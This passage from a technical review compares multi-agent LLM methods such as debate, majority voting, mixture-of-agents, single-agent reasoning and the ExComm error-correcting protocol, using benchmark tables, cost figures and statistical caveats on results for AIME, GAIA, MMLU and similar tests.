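| Decentralized debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
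| Decentralized debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralized debate, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote averaged higher than every version of the debate, so under PACE's directional rule the later rounds produced no gain on average.

Qwen's lower average under debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where two rounds of decentralized debate reached 76% accuracy, compared with 99% for the vote. On the other six benchmarks, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's vote, however, still led its best debate by more than two points on those six.

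Choi and colleagues repeated part of the test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Voting scored 94.3% on the word problems, against 94.0% for the best debate, and the two tied on a common-sense benchmark. They also gave the 7-billion-parameter agents different personas. On the medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% by debating and 82.4% by voting. On the word problems, a team with a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% by debating.

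One remedy is to make agents less likely to abandon a good answer. When Choi and colleagues had each agent keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, the average accuracy of two-round debate with Qwen rose to about 76%, still slightly below voting. In another version, they locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, and accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, but this method requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

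Sajjadi Mohammadabadi made the same comparison using his own debate logs. Voting on the first-round answers would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, with an uncertainty interval ranging from a 5.1-point loss to a 3.4-point gain.

### Nine votes against three agents for three rounds

A vote over only the debate's first-round answers is a weak baseline, because the debate goes on to generate many more. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared a debate that produced nine answers, from three agents over three rounds, with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. They tested both methods on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, using 100 questions per task.

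| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

The only clear difference in accuracy between debate and voting was on CommonsenseQA, where voting led by 2.3 points. The debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Both methods generated about the same number of output tokens, so nearly all the extra tokens were input. With the same total number of tokens, voting could have used about 31 samples instead of nine.

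Most of the debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed level through the fifth round. Stopping a debate early can therefore save money.

Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether variety among the agents would help. Giving the three agents personas that differed as much as possible lowered the debate's average from 84.4% to 81.9%. Near-identical personas were worse still, lowering the CommonsenseQA score by 7.3 points relative to a debate without personas. Playing any role therefore seems to hurt a small model, though variety among the roles recovered a little of the loss.

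Mixing models was less harmful but gave debate no advantage. The researchers built 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples from the same models. The vote averaged 89.4% and the debate 88.4%, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. With teams of five agents drawn from four models, debate did about as well as a vote over 15 samples, and one such arrangement beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU. Weak models often gained a lot from joining a mixed team, but voting produced the same gain without any messages between agents.

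The experiment also showed that debate can look worse than it is when the transcript fills the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Some reasoning models write so much that this happens after a round or two, leaving no room for an answer, and the scorer counts the empty answer as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points until Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected cases with a larger window, which reduced the gap to less than 0.1 points. Any earlier study that let reasoning models debate in a small window may have the same problem.

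### How debates lose correct answers

Agents in a debate see their peers' answers and also get a second chance at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the two effects by running teams of ten identical agents for three rounds, with a vote at the end, under three conditions. In the debate, agents revised their answers after reading those of their nine peers. In self-correction, they received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In the noise control, they read peers' solutions to unrelated problems.

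GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in grade-school word problems with larger, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics and econometrics.

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
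| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never came first, although its deficits with Llama were small enough to be chance. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as self-correction. On GSM-Hard, Qwen scored only 25.6% with a single first answer. Debate improved greatly on that score, but self-correction produced the same improvement without any messages between agents, so the peers' answers do not explain it.

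However, the set-up put debate at a disadvantage. Each agent saw a peer's answer and stated confidence but at most 140 tokens of the peer's reasoning, which left little to check. An agent that can't follow its peers' reasoning can do little more than count how many agree.

The agents tended to follow the majority. On GSM-Hard, an average of 83.5% of the Qwen agents in a team ended on the same answer after a debate, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. For Llama, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Agreement rose for both models while accuracy fell slightly. The tendency to follow the majority barely changed when each agent read two peers instead of nine. Qwen agents adopted the most common peer answer 69.4% of the time with two peers and 73.4% with nine.

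The rates of correction and corruption varied widely between benchmarks, even for one model. On MMLU-Hard, Ministral agents fixed 17.7% of their wrong answers after reading their peers and abandoned 14.8% of their right ones. On GSM-Hard, they fixed 10.7% and abandoned 70.0%.

In debates between Qwen agents, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong on both tests, but debate still did worse than self-correction. Ferreira and colleagues also found almost twice as many helpful changes as harmful ones, but no advantage over voting. This is partly because many corrections are redundant. If four out of five agents are right and the fifth switches to their answer, the agents' average accuracy rises, but the majority answer was already correct.

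Harmful changes can matter more because they can remove the disagreement that would have led the user to doubt the answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer after debate on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A rule that draws more samples only when the answers differ, like those in the previous section, would have accepted all of these wrong answers.

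A debate can also end with the right answer outvoted. After Llama's debates on MMLU-Hard, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 69.3% of questions, but the vote was right on only 45.0%. More rounds of the same debate seem unlikely to recover those answers, since the agents were already converging on the majority.

### One agent with the whole thinking budget

A buyer can also spend the budget on a single, longer chain of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five multi-agent designs, all with the same cap on thinking tokens. The test questions came from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue, both of which require a model to connect several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

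The multi-agent designs divided the budget in different ways:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into steps, and a different worker handles each step and passes its result on.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticize each other.
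- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

All of these except the ensemble use a final model call to combine the results. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two tests.

| Design | 1,000 thinking tokens | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Debate | 38.8% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Roles | 38.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
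| Sequential | 37.9% | 38.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks | 36.9% | 38.3% | 39.9% |
| Ensemble | 33.3% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

The single agent led by three points at 1,000 tokens but by only 0.3 points at 10,000. Dividing a small budget among several agents probably leaves each too few tokens to finish its reasoning, and a larger budget removes that problem. At 100 tokens, the single agent fell behind most of the multi-agent designs, but the models barely reasoned at that budget.

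The one consistent exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the ordinary single agent by three to five points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela also tried telling the single agent to list possible interpretations of the question before answering. Debate led this version by at most three points, and the two were level at 2,000 tokens. So a better prompt could provide much of the gain from adding a second debater.

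The caps did not guarantee equal spending. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer than 300 visible reasoning tokens on average as a single agent and about twice as many in the sequential design. The sequential design did worse despite this advantage. The two designs disagreed on 196 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and the single agent was right on 124 of those. The experiment did not include a plain majority vote, so it compares communication with longer thinking, not with more samples.

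Tran and Kiela expected several agents to do better when a single agent could no longer make good use of its context. To test this, they damaged the context in four ways and compared Qwen3-30B as a single agent with the sequential design. The single agent stayed ahead when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the sequential design won at 70%. Deleting tokens narrowed the gap but didn't give the sequential design a lasting lead. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

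This result gives only limited support for using several agents on long research tasks. An agent that has read many web pages has a context full of loosely related text, which resembles the added sentences more than the random replacements. But the experiment was small, and real contexts can be much longer.

### Experiments that favor communication

Wunderlich and colleagues report the results most favorable to communication over voting with a similar amount of computation. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and varied the number of samples, agents, rounds and layers. They estimated how long the hardware would take to run each arrangement, including the time for calculations and for moving the model's weights through memory. The table shows the best arrangement of each method, up to about 20 times the computation of one attempt.

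| Method | Best arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate gained 1.3 points over voting, and mixture-of-agents gained 2.7. Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, so a larger vote would not have closed the gap. Even a small mixture-of-agents, with three proposers and one aggregator, scored 70.1%. It uses four model calls, fewer than half as many as the vote, although the aggregator's input also includes the three proposals.

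Each score is uncertain by about three points either way. If the methods had answered separate sets of questions, the interval around the 2.7-point gain would run from about -1.3 to +6.7. They all answered the same questions, so the interval is probably narrower. But the group chose the best of several arrangements using the same questions it reports scores on, so some of each method's lead may be luck. The pattern is more convincing than any single difference, because several mixture-of-agents arrangements beat votes of similar cost, and some did so on a second benchmark and with a smaller model.

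The quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the aggregator. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter aggregator with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, while replacing the proposers lowered it to 52.9%, well below the accuracy of one attempt by the large model. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend one more proposer than layers, and a plain vote when the budget covers fewer than about three attempts.

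Sajjadi Mohammadabadi got the opposite result on the same benchmark. He had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds, then compared their accuracy with a curve of voting accuracy against total tokens. The debate scored 56.7%, 1.5 points below the curve. The interval for this difference, -6.5 to +3.5 points, is consistent with a small gain but not a large one. A two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the curve, with an interval from -11.8 to -2.8.

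The difference in model size may explain some of this, since an aggregator has to recognize a good argument. How cost is measured probably matters too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted input and output tokens equally. Hardware can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output one token at a time, so an estimate of running time will usually give input tokens less weight. The weight they get in API prices falls somewhere between the two.

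The other positive result comes from online shopping. Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, had models use a product's picture and title to infer a detail the text did not state, such as the neckline of a dress. They report that two GPT-4o agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9% on 1,610 questions, while a vote over ten separate GPT-4o answers scored 86.7%. Both methods made ten model calls, but the debate used more tokens.

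That 1.2-point lead appears too large. The reported debate score matches the result of choosing the best number of rounds for each product category, which the researchers could know only after seeing the results. In their separate test, debate fixed at five rounds scored 86.8% overall, although its category scores average 87.2%. With either figure, debate leads voting by half a point or less.

A shorter debate, with two agents and a single exchange, did better. It scored 87.4%, 0.7 points above the vote, using four calls instead of ten. The difference is about 12 questions, and Huang and Caragea picked this arrangement out of seven. In their logs, GPT-4o agents were changing more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse by the third round, which may be why more rounds did not help. Adding agents did not help either. Five agents with one exchange scored 86.2%, below the vote at the same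 number of calls.

### When each agent sees different evidence

In all the experiments so far, every agent had the same question and information. In theory, communication has its clearest advantage when agents start with different evidence, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested that case. In each of 200 problems, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates. All five agents saw four facts that favored a wrong candidate. Another six facts favored the right candidate, but each agent saw only two of them.

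| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote over 5 agents | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 samples | 1.0% |

Debate beat the fitted voting curve by 7.3 points (interval 2.4 to 12.2), as theory predicts. The 30-sample vote used almost as many tokens as the debate. More votes made the result worse because the most common answer was wrong.

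But debate did worse than the placebo, in which each message came from an unrelated problem. In the logs, 79% of first-round answers named the wrong candidate. When an agent's four peers all agreed with it on that candidate, it changed its answer 4% of the time in a real debate and 63% of the time after reading irrelevant messages. The irrelevant messages seem to have helped by breaking up a false consensus, so debate's lead over voting does not show that the agents combined their facts. The placebo was an imperfect control because it used 48% more tokens than the debate and the same four candidate names appeared in every problem.

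Giving all the facts to one agent was far more accurate than any of these methods and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. In a smaller test with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a single agent with all the facts solved all 50 problems, while the debating agents solved none. About 94% of the model's text was private reasoning that the other agents could not read, so reasoning models may need explicit instructions about which findings to share.

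### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalyzed the published results of nine studies, which covered 516 multi-agent arrangements. Five of the studies compared their arrangements with both a single greedy answer, for which the model always picks the most likely next token, and a baseline that used several samples. The agents beat the greedy answer in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 they did not beat the sampled baseline.

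Many of the original leads were small, and only 15 of the 53 were too large to be easily explained by chance. The 70 leads that remained are not all established gains either, because the sampled baseline often used fewer resources than the agents. In the audit of all five studies, 7 of 358 arrangements led a baseline that used at least as many resources, and 107 were undecided.

Across the eight studies with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 points below it and failed to beat it in 74% of comparisons. Their average was below the baseline in each of the eight. In the ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, the average gain was 2.0 points.

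We cannot infer from these averages how often communication helps in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi selected the studies by hand, and six of the nine were skeptical audits of multi-agent systems. One paper supplied 180 of the 516 arrangements, and leaving it out reduces the average deficit from 4.2 to 2.9 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit also includes the experiments by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, so it is not independent support for their results.

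The studies matched different quantities, including thinking tokens, number of steps and number of agents, and some did not report what they matched. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 points where researchers enforced a shared resource limit. The 1.2-point figure comes from only two studies, one of which is Tran and Kiela's comparison with a single chain of reasoning.

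Results for the same method can also differ between papers. One method beat its baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit. The two papers may have used different baselines or tasks.

### Why the results disagree

The best method can change even within a single study that uses the same protocol throughout. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) gave a greedy answer, a three-sample vote and a two-agent debate the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. Each method came first at least once across four combinations of model and test.

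| Test and model | Greedy answer | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Some of these results probably reflect the settings more than the methods. The debate split its 960 tokens among seven short calls, which may have left too little room to work through an arithmetic problem. On GSM8K, Ministral's accuracy with voting was far below its accuracy with greedy decoding because random sampling sometimes produced nonsensical arithmetic. Debate beat voting by 4.6 points in that case, so testing it alone would have made debate look like the better method.

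Debate also used more tokens than voting under the equal limit. On MuSiQue, the median vote generated between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the median debate between 422 and 518. Debate's 3.4-point lead with Llama may therefore come partly from generating more tokens. Matching the tokens actually used would have given voting several more samples and might have changed the conclusion.

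Debate's value also depended on how much the sampled answers disagreed. With Llama on MuSiQue, debate corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and overturned 37 of its right ones. On the 74 questions where all three samples gave different answers, it corrected 16 and overturned 2. The vote has no majority on such questions, so debate has few right answers to overturn. Hu and colleagues tested a rule that starts a debate only when all three answers differ. It beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance, and the researchers did not test whether a few more votes would have done as well.

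Stronger models could change the results in either direction. They are probably better at judging an argument, which would help debate, but they also make fewer errors for debate to correct. Tran and Kiela cite work by Kim and colleagues in which the advantage of multi-agent systems shrank or reversed as the underlying model improved. Most of the experiments in this section used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and none used a frontier model from 2026.

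The tasks were also easier and shorter than the problems that might justify a large budget. The mathematics was mostly arithmetic and grade-school word problems, with some college-level multiple choice, and almost none of the agents could search the web or run code. The audit includes 18 comparisons on software and command-line tasks, where multi-agent systems trailed a single agent by 4.2 points on average but did better in 5 comparisons. In an exploratory test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents with split evidence and a Python check scored 8.7 points higher than agents in a placebo debate, but with only 80 problems, the interval ran from -1.3 to +18.8.

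## Correcting agents' errors while they work: the ExComm experiments on AIME and GAIA

A Python check appeared to help the agents in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's exploratory test, but 80 problems were too few to be sure. *ExComm* builds its protocol around such checks. When its agents disagree about a fact, a separate module tests it with tools and sends them a short verdict while they are still working. The agents never exchange full answers.

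### What happens after each step

The researchers added their protocol to Co-Sight, an existing agent framework. They call each agent's to-do list its plan and its document of facts its beliefs. After each step, a Consistency Module does the following:

1. It reads all the agents' beliefs and lists the conflicts, meaning claims on the same topic that cannot all be true.
2. For each conflict, it runs its own tool loop to find the correct claim, without assuming that any of the agents is right.
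3. It writes a resolution, which contains the correct claim, the reason for it, and a list of the agents that should receive it.
4. Those agents add the resolution to their beliefs as an outside suggestion and keep their original claims. The researchers call this a soft update.

When the agents finish, a majority vote picks the final answer.

In the earlier example of the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8, one agent finds 96 and another stops at 72. The module records the topic, the two agents and their claims. After Python confirms that both numbers are divisible by 6 and 8, the module sends 96 to both agents, with the explanation that both numbers qualify and 96 is larger.

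This check compares only the two numbers in dispute. If the agents had proposed 48 and 72, it would have picked 72, which is also wrong, unless the module also looked for larger multiples. If every agent had stopped at 72, there would have been no conflict to find.

A Trajectory Diversification Module compares the agents' plans and looks for duplicates. If two agents both plan to count down from 100 and test each number, the module leaves one plan alone and tells the other agent to list the multiples of 6 below 100, keep those also divisible by 8, and return the largest. This doesn't correct factual errors, but it makes the two agents less likely to make the same mistake.

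In the logs for one AIME 2024 problem, an agent mistook an astroid, a four-pointed star-shaped curve, for a circle. The Consistency Module detected that the agents disagreed, verified the astroid's equation and sent the result, and the agent recovered. On an AIME 2025 geometry problem, all the agents planned to use coordinates. The Diversification Module assigned one agent to try classical geometry instead, and only that agent solved the problem.

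On one GAIA question, the module confused two units and "corrected" a valid calculation. The agents still had their original result next to the bad suggestion, spotted the error and answered correctly. The researchers acknowledge that repeated wrong verdicts could still mislead the agents.

### How often errors produce a conflict

The protocol can only catch an error if some other agent holds a different belief. To find out how often that happens, the researchers ran four independent Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents on AIME and GAIA and had other language models judge the logs. Each judge received a reference solution, listed an agent's factual errors, and compared each error with what the other three agents had written up to the same step. It then chose one of five labels:

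- another agent already had the correct fact;
- another agent had a different fact that was also wrong;
- all the other agents made the same error;
- no other agent mentioned the fact;
- the supposed error was not an error, in which case the researchers left it out.

Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-nano and Flash-Lite itself acted as judges, and the researchers averaged their results. Across the benchmarks, 67% to 71.5% of the errors conflicted with another agent's belief.

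That range combines the first two labels, so it measures how many errors the module could notice. Another agent already had the right fact for a smaller share of errors, but the combined figure does not show how much smaller. When both claims are wrong, the module has to work out the answer itself. The module could not notice the remaining errors, a little under a third, because every agent shared them or no other agent had reached that fact.

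### Accuracy with four agents

The researchers tested the protocol with three models. They compared it with a single agent, a vote over four independent agents, versions of both in which each agent periodically revised its own work, and a tree search. Each score is an average over three runs. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, the largest of the three models.

| Test | One agent | One agent, self-revision | Vote over four | Vote over four, self-revision | Tree search | ExComm |
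|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 88.9% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 69.7% | 69.2% | 76.4% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
| GAIA Level 1 | 53.7% | 53.2% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| GAIA Level 2 | 39.7% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 45.0% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| GAIA Level 3 | 21.0% | 23.8% | 22.8% | 29.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| Average | 52.9% | 53.3% | 59.1% | 59.5% | 58.0% | 63.0% |

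ExComm beat the plain vote on all five tests, by 3.9 points on average. About two-thirds of that lead comes from AIME 2025 and GAIA Level 3. On Level 3, agents that only revised their own work did slightly better than the communicating ones, so the gain there may not require communication.

With Flash-Lite, the four communicating agents averaged 46.2%, which was 5.7 points above the best of these baselines. With Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, the lead was about five points. (The paper's abstract puts it at 5.2 and its results section at 5.0.)

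Those leads exclude the two other communication methods the researchers tried, debate and mixture-of-agents, which they adapted so that Flash-Lite agents shared their progress while working. In debate, agents repeatedly read one another's progress and revised their reasoning. In mixture-of-agents, a central step merged the agents' progress, and all four continued from the merged version.

| Four Flash-Lite agents | Adapted debate | Adapted mixture-of-agents | ExComm |
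|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 64.4% | 63.9% | 72.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 52.8% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
| GAIA Level 1 | 49.3% | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| GAIA Level 2 | 30.0% | 34.0% | 30.8% |
| GAIA Level 3 | 8.3% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Average | 41.0% | 42.6% | 46.2% |

ExComm beat the best baseline without communication by 5.7 points and the adapted mixture-of-agents, its closest competitor, by 3.6. Nearly all of that 3.6-point lead comes from AIME. Averaged over the three GAIA levels, ExComm scored 32.6% and mixture-of-agents 32.1%, and mixture-of-agents was ahead on Level 2. On AIME 2024, both adapted methods scored slightly below a plain vote over four agents, which got 65.3%.

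The researchers argue that broad sharing makes agents converge too soon. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, found a similar effect on 11 optimization tasks. Agents that read each other's complete solutions converged within one round and mostly stayed close to the first solution they saw. Criticism helped only when the model could easily find which rule a solution broke and fix it. When agents disagree about something Python can check, the error is among the easiest to fix, which fits the stronger results on AIME.

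The diversity scores in *ExComm* support this only in part. They measure how little wording the agents' trajectories share, with 100 meaning no overlap. ExComm scored 60.5, debate 53.0 and mixture-of-agents 4.2. Mixture-of-agents scored so low because its four agents restart from the same text after every merge, so their final vote is close to one agent's answer. Yet it was more accurate than debate on average and almost tied with ExComm on GAIA. On questions that depend on finding facts, pooling what the agents have found may help more than keeping their reasoning different.

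### What the error-recovery rates measure

The researchers also used the three judge models to estimate the share of each method's errors that the agents corrected before the final answer. The figures below are averages over the five tests.

| Method | Flash-Lite | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 18.5% | 47.8% |
| Independent agents, self-revision | 19.9% | 57.7% |
| Tree search | 12.9% | 51.4% |
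| ExComm | 38.7% | 61.8% |

With Flash-Lite, the communicating agents corrected about twice as many of their errors as the independent ones. Qwen3.5-4B was much better at correcting itself, which left fewer errors for its peers to find, and self-revision alone provided most of the improvement. On AIME 2024, Qwen agents recovered from 69.8% of their errors with self-revision and 70.7% with ExComm.

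The recovery rate depends partly on final accuracy, so it is not independent evidence that the agents' reasoning improved. The researchers told the judges that a trajectory with a wrong final answer must contain at least one uncorrected error. A method that gets more answers right will therefore tend to have a higher recovery rate, whatever caused the improvement. The rate also does not count errors that a method prevents.

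The researchers chose this kind of judge because an earlier benchmark, ProcessBench, showed that models agreed well with people about where the first error in a solution occurs. They acknowledge that deciding whether an agent later recovered is harder. The reference solution helps the judge, particularly on GAIA, where it would otherwise not know what a web search should have found.

### Which module produces the gain

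The researchers started with four independent Flash-Lite agents and added the parts of the protocol one at a time to separate their effects. They first added a Consistency Module in which each verdict overwrote the agent's belief, then replaced overwriting with soft updates, and finally added the Diversification Module.

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 errors recovered | GAIA Level 3 accuracy | GAIA Level 3 errors recovered |
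|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 65.3% | 32.6% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| With Consistency Module | 68.3% | 33.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| With soft updates | 71.4% | 33.6% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| With Diversification Module | 72.5% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 25.6% |

On AIME 2024, checking disputed facts and sending soft updates accounted for 6.1 of the 7.2 points gained. On GAIA Level 3, they accounted for only 0.3 of the 5.8 points, and the other 5.5 came with the Diversification Module. Most of the improvement on the hardest tool-use questions therefore came from changing the agents' plans rather than correcting their errors.

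These differences amount to few questions. GAIA's public validation set has only 26 Level 3 questions, and if the researchers used all of them, 5.5 points is between one and two questions per run. The 3.1-point AIME gain from soft updates is about one problem in 30.

In the same experiment, the accuracy gains on AIME 2024 did not match the gains in error recovery, although the researchers present recovery as the reason the method works. The Consistency Module, which is meant to correct errors, and the soft updates together raised the recovery rate by only 1 point, while raising accuracy by 6.1 points. The Diversification Module raised recovery by 17 points and accuracy by 1.1.

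This may be because the two modules depend on each other. If two agents follow the same plan, they may make the same mistake, and the Consistency Module has no contradiction to detect. If one of them is given a different approach, it can produce a contradictory result, and the Consistency Module then checks both.

The geometry problem from AIME 2025, which only the redirected agent solved, suggests the dependence is mutual. If all four agents give an answer and only one is right, the correct answer can at best reach a four-way tie in a majority vote, and only if all four answers differ. A new approach that only one agent tries will rarely change the result unless something persuades the other agents or gives that answer more weight. But the experiment didn't test the Diversification Module alone, so it can't show how much the modules depend on each other.

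### Four communicating agents against eight independent ones

The comparison of most interest to a buyer is between four communicating agents and a larger independent group. The researchers ran it with Flash-Lite.

| Test | ExComm, 4 agents | Independent vote, 8 agents | Independent with self-revision, 8 agents | ExComm, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.5% | 71.5% | 69.4% | 74.6% |
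| AIME 2025 | 60.6% | 60.4% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| GAIA Level 1 | 52.2% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 59.3% |
| GAIA Level 2 | 30.8% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 40.8% |
| GAIA Level 3 | 14.8% | 12.5% | 9.6% | 14.0% |
| AIME average | 66.5% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| GAIA average | 32.6% | 30.6% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

The four communicating agents had the higher average on both benchmarks, by 0.5 points on AIME and 2.0 on GAIA, but they did not lead on every test. On AIME 2025, they scored below the self-revising agents. On GAIA Level 2, they scored below both groups in the table and slightly below an eight-way tree search, which got 30.9%. Their GAIA lead comes mainly from Level 1, the easiest questions.

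With eight agents on each side, the communicating agents scored 3.3 points higher than the independent vote on AIME and 7.4 points higher on GAIA. Doubling the number of communicating agents helped on every test except GAIA Level 3.

The four communicating agents took a median of 10.45 minutes per problem, compared with 7.94 for the eight independent agents and 9.57 for the eight that revised their own work. The researchers emphasize the comparison with the self-revising agents, but the communicating agents took 32% longer than a plain vote. The extra time comes mainly from the Consistency Module's tool loop and partly from the analysis of plans. A vote waits for its slowest agent, so four independent agents would probably finish sooner than eight, and the protocol itself probably adds more than the 2.5-minute difference.

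The evidence on cost is narrower than the evidence on accuracy. *ExComm* reports API cost in a single graph, which covers only Flash-Lite on AIME 2024 and shows normalized costs rather than dollar amounts. In that graph, the four communicating agents cost less than the groups of eight. If each solver agent costs about the same with or without communication, the two modules together must cost less than four additional agents, and the whole system costs more than four independent attempts but less than eight.

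That saving may not carry over to GAIA, where agents incur tool costs, which Daruki and colleagues count alongside tokens. The Consistency Module also makes tool calls to settle disputes. Agents with different plans may repeat fewer searches, or they may open new lines of search that cost more. Showing that costs are lower on GAIA would require separate measurements.

### How much a gap of half a point can show

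The two AIME contests have 60 problems in total, so each method gives 180 answers over three runs. The four communicating agents' lead over the eight independent ones is 0.5% of these, or about one answer.

To see how much chance could contribute, suppose a method's vote is right on problem $i$ with probability $q_i$. If we rerun it $R$ times on the same $m$ problems, the standard error of its average score is

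$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i(1-q_i)}.$$

If every problem had the same 66% chance, this would be 3.5 points for 60 problems and three runs. Real problems vary more, and those that a method always solves or always fails add no noise. Suppose a method always solves 30 of the problems, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its expected score is 66.7%, and the sum is 20 × 0.25 = 5. Its standard error is then

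$$\frac{1}{60}\sqrt{\frac{5}{3}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

If both methods are this noisy, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 3.0 points. A 95% interval around the measured 0.5-point lead would run from about -5.5 to +6.5 points.

Repeated measurements with another model suggest a similar amount of noise. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) ran a model 128 times on each AIME 2024 problem and divided the attempts into 16 sets of eight. The average score was 27.7%, and the standard deviation across sets was 2.0 points, about 70% of the 2.9 points expected if every problem had been equally hard. Applying the same proportion to the 3.5 points above gives 2.4 points for each method and an interval of about ±7 points for the difference. The comparison is rough because those scores came from single attempts, not votes.

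A gap of half a point therefore cannot show that four communicating agents are better than eight independent ones. It also cannot show that the two methods are within a few points of each other, because the data are compatible with the communicating agents being five points worse. Under the example's assumptions, the researchers would need more than 400 runs of each method to shrink the interval to half a point either way, and the money would be better spent on more problems.

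These intervals also cover only reruns on the same 60 problems. The uncertainty about results on other contest problems is larger, because these 60 may happen to suit one method.

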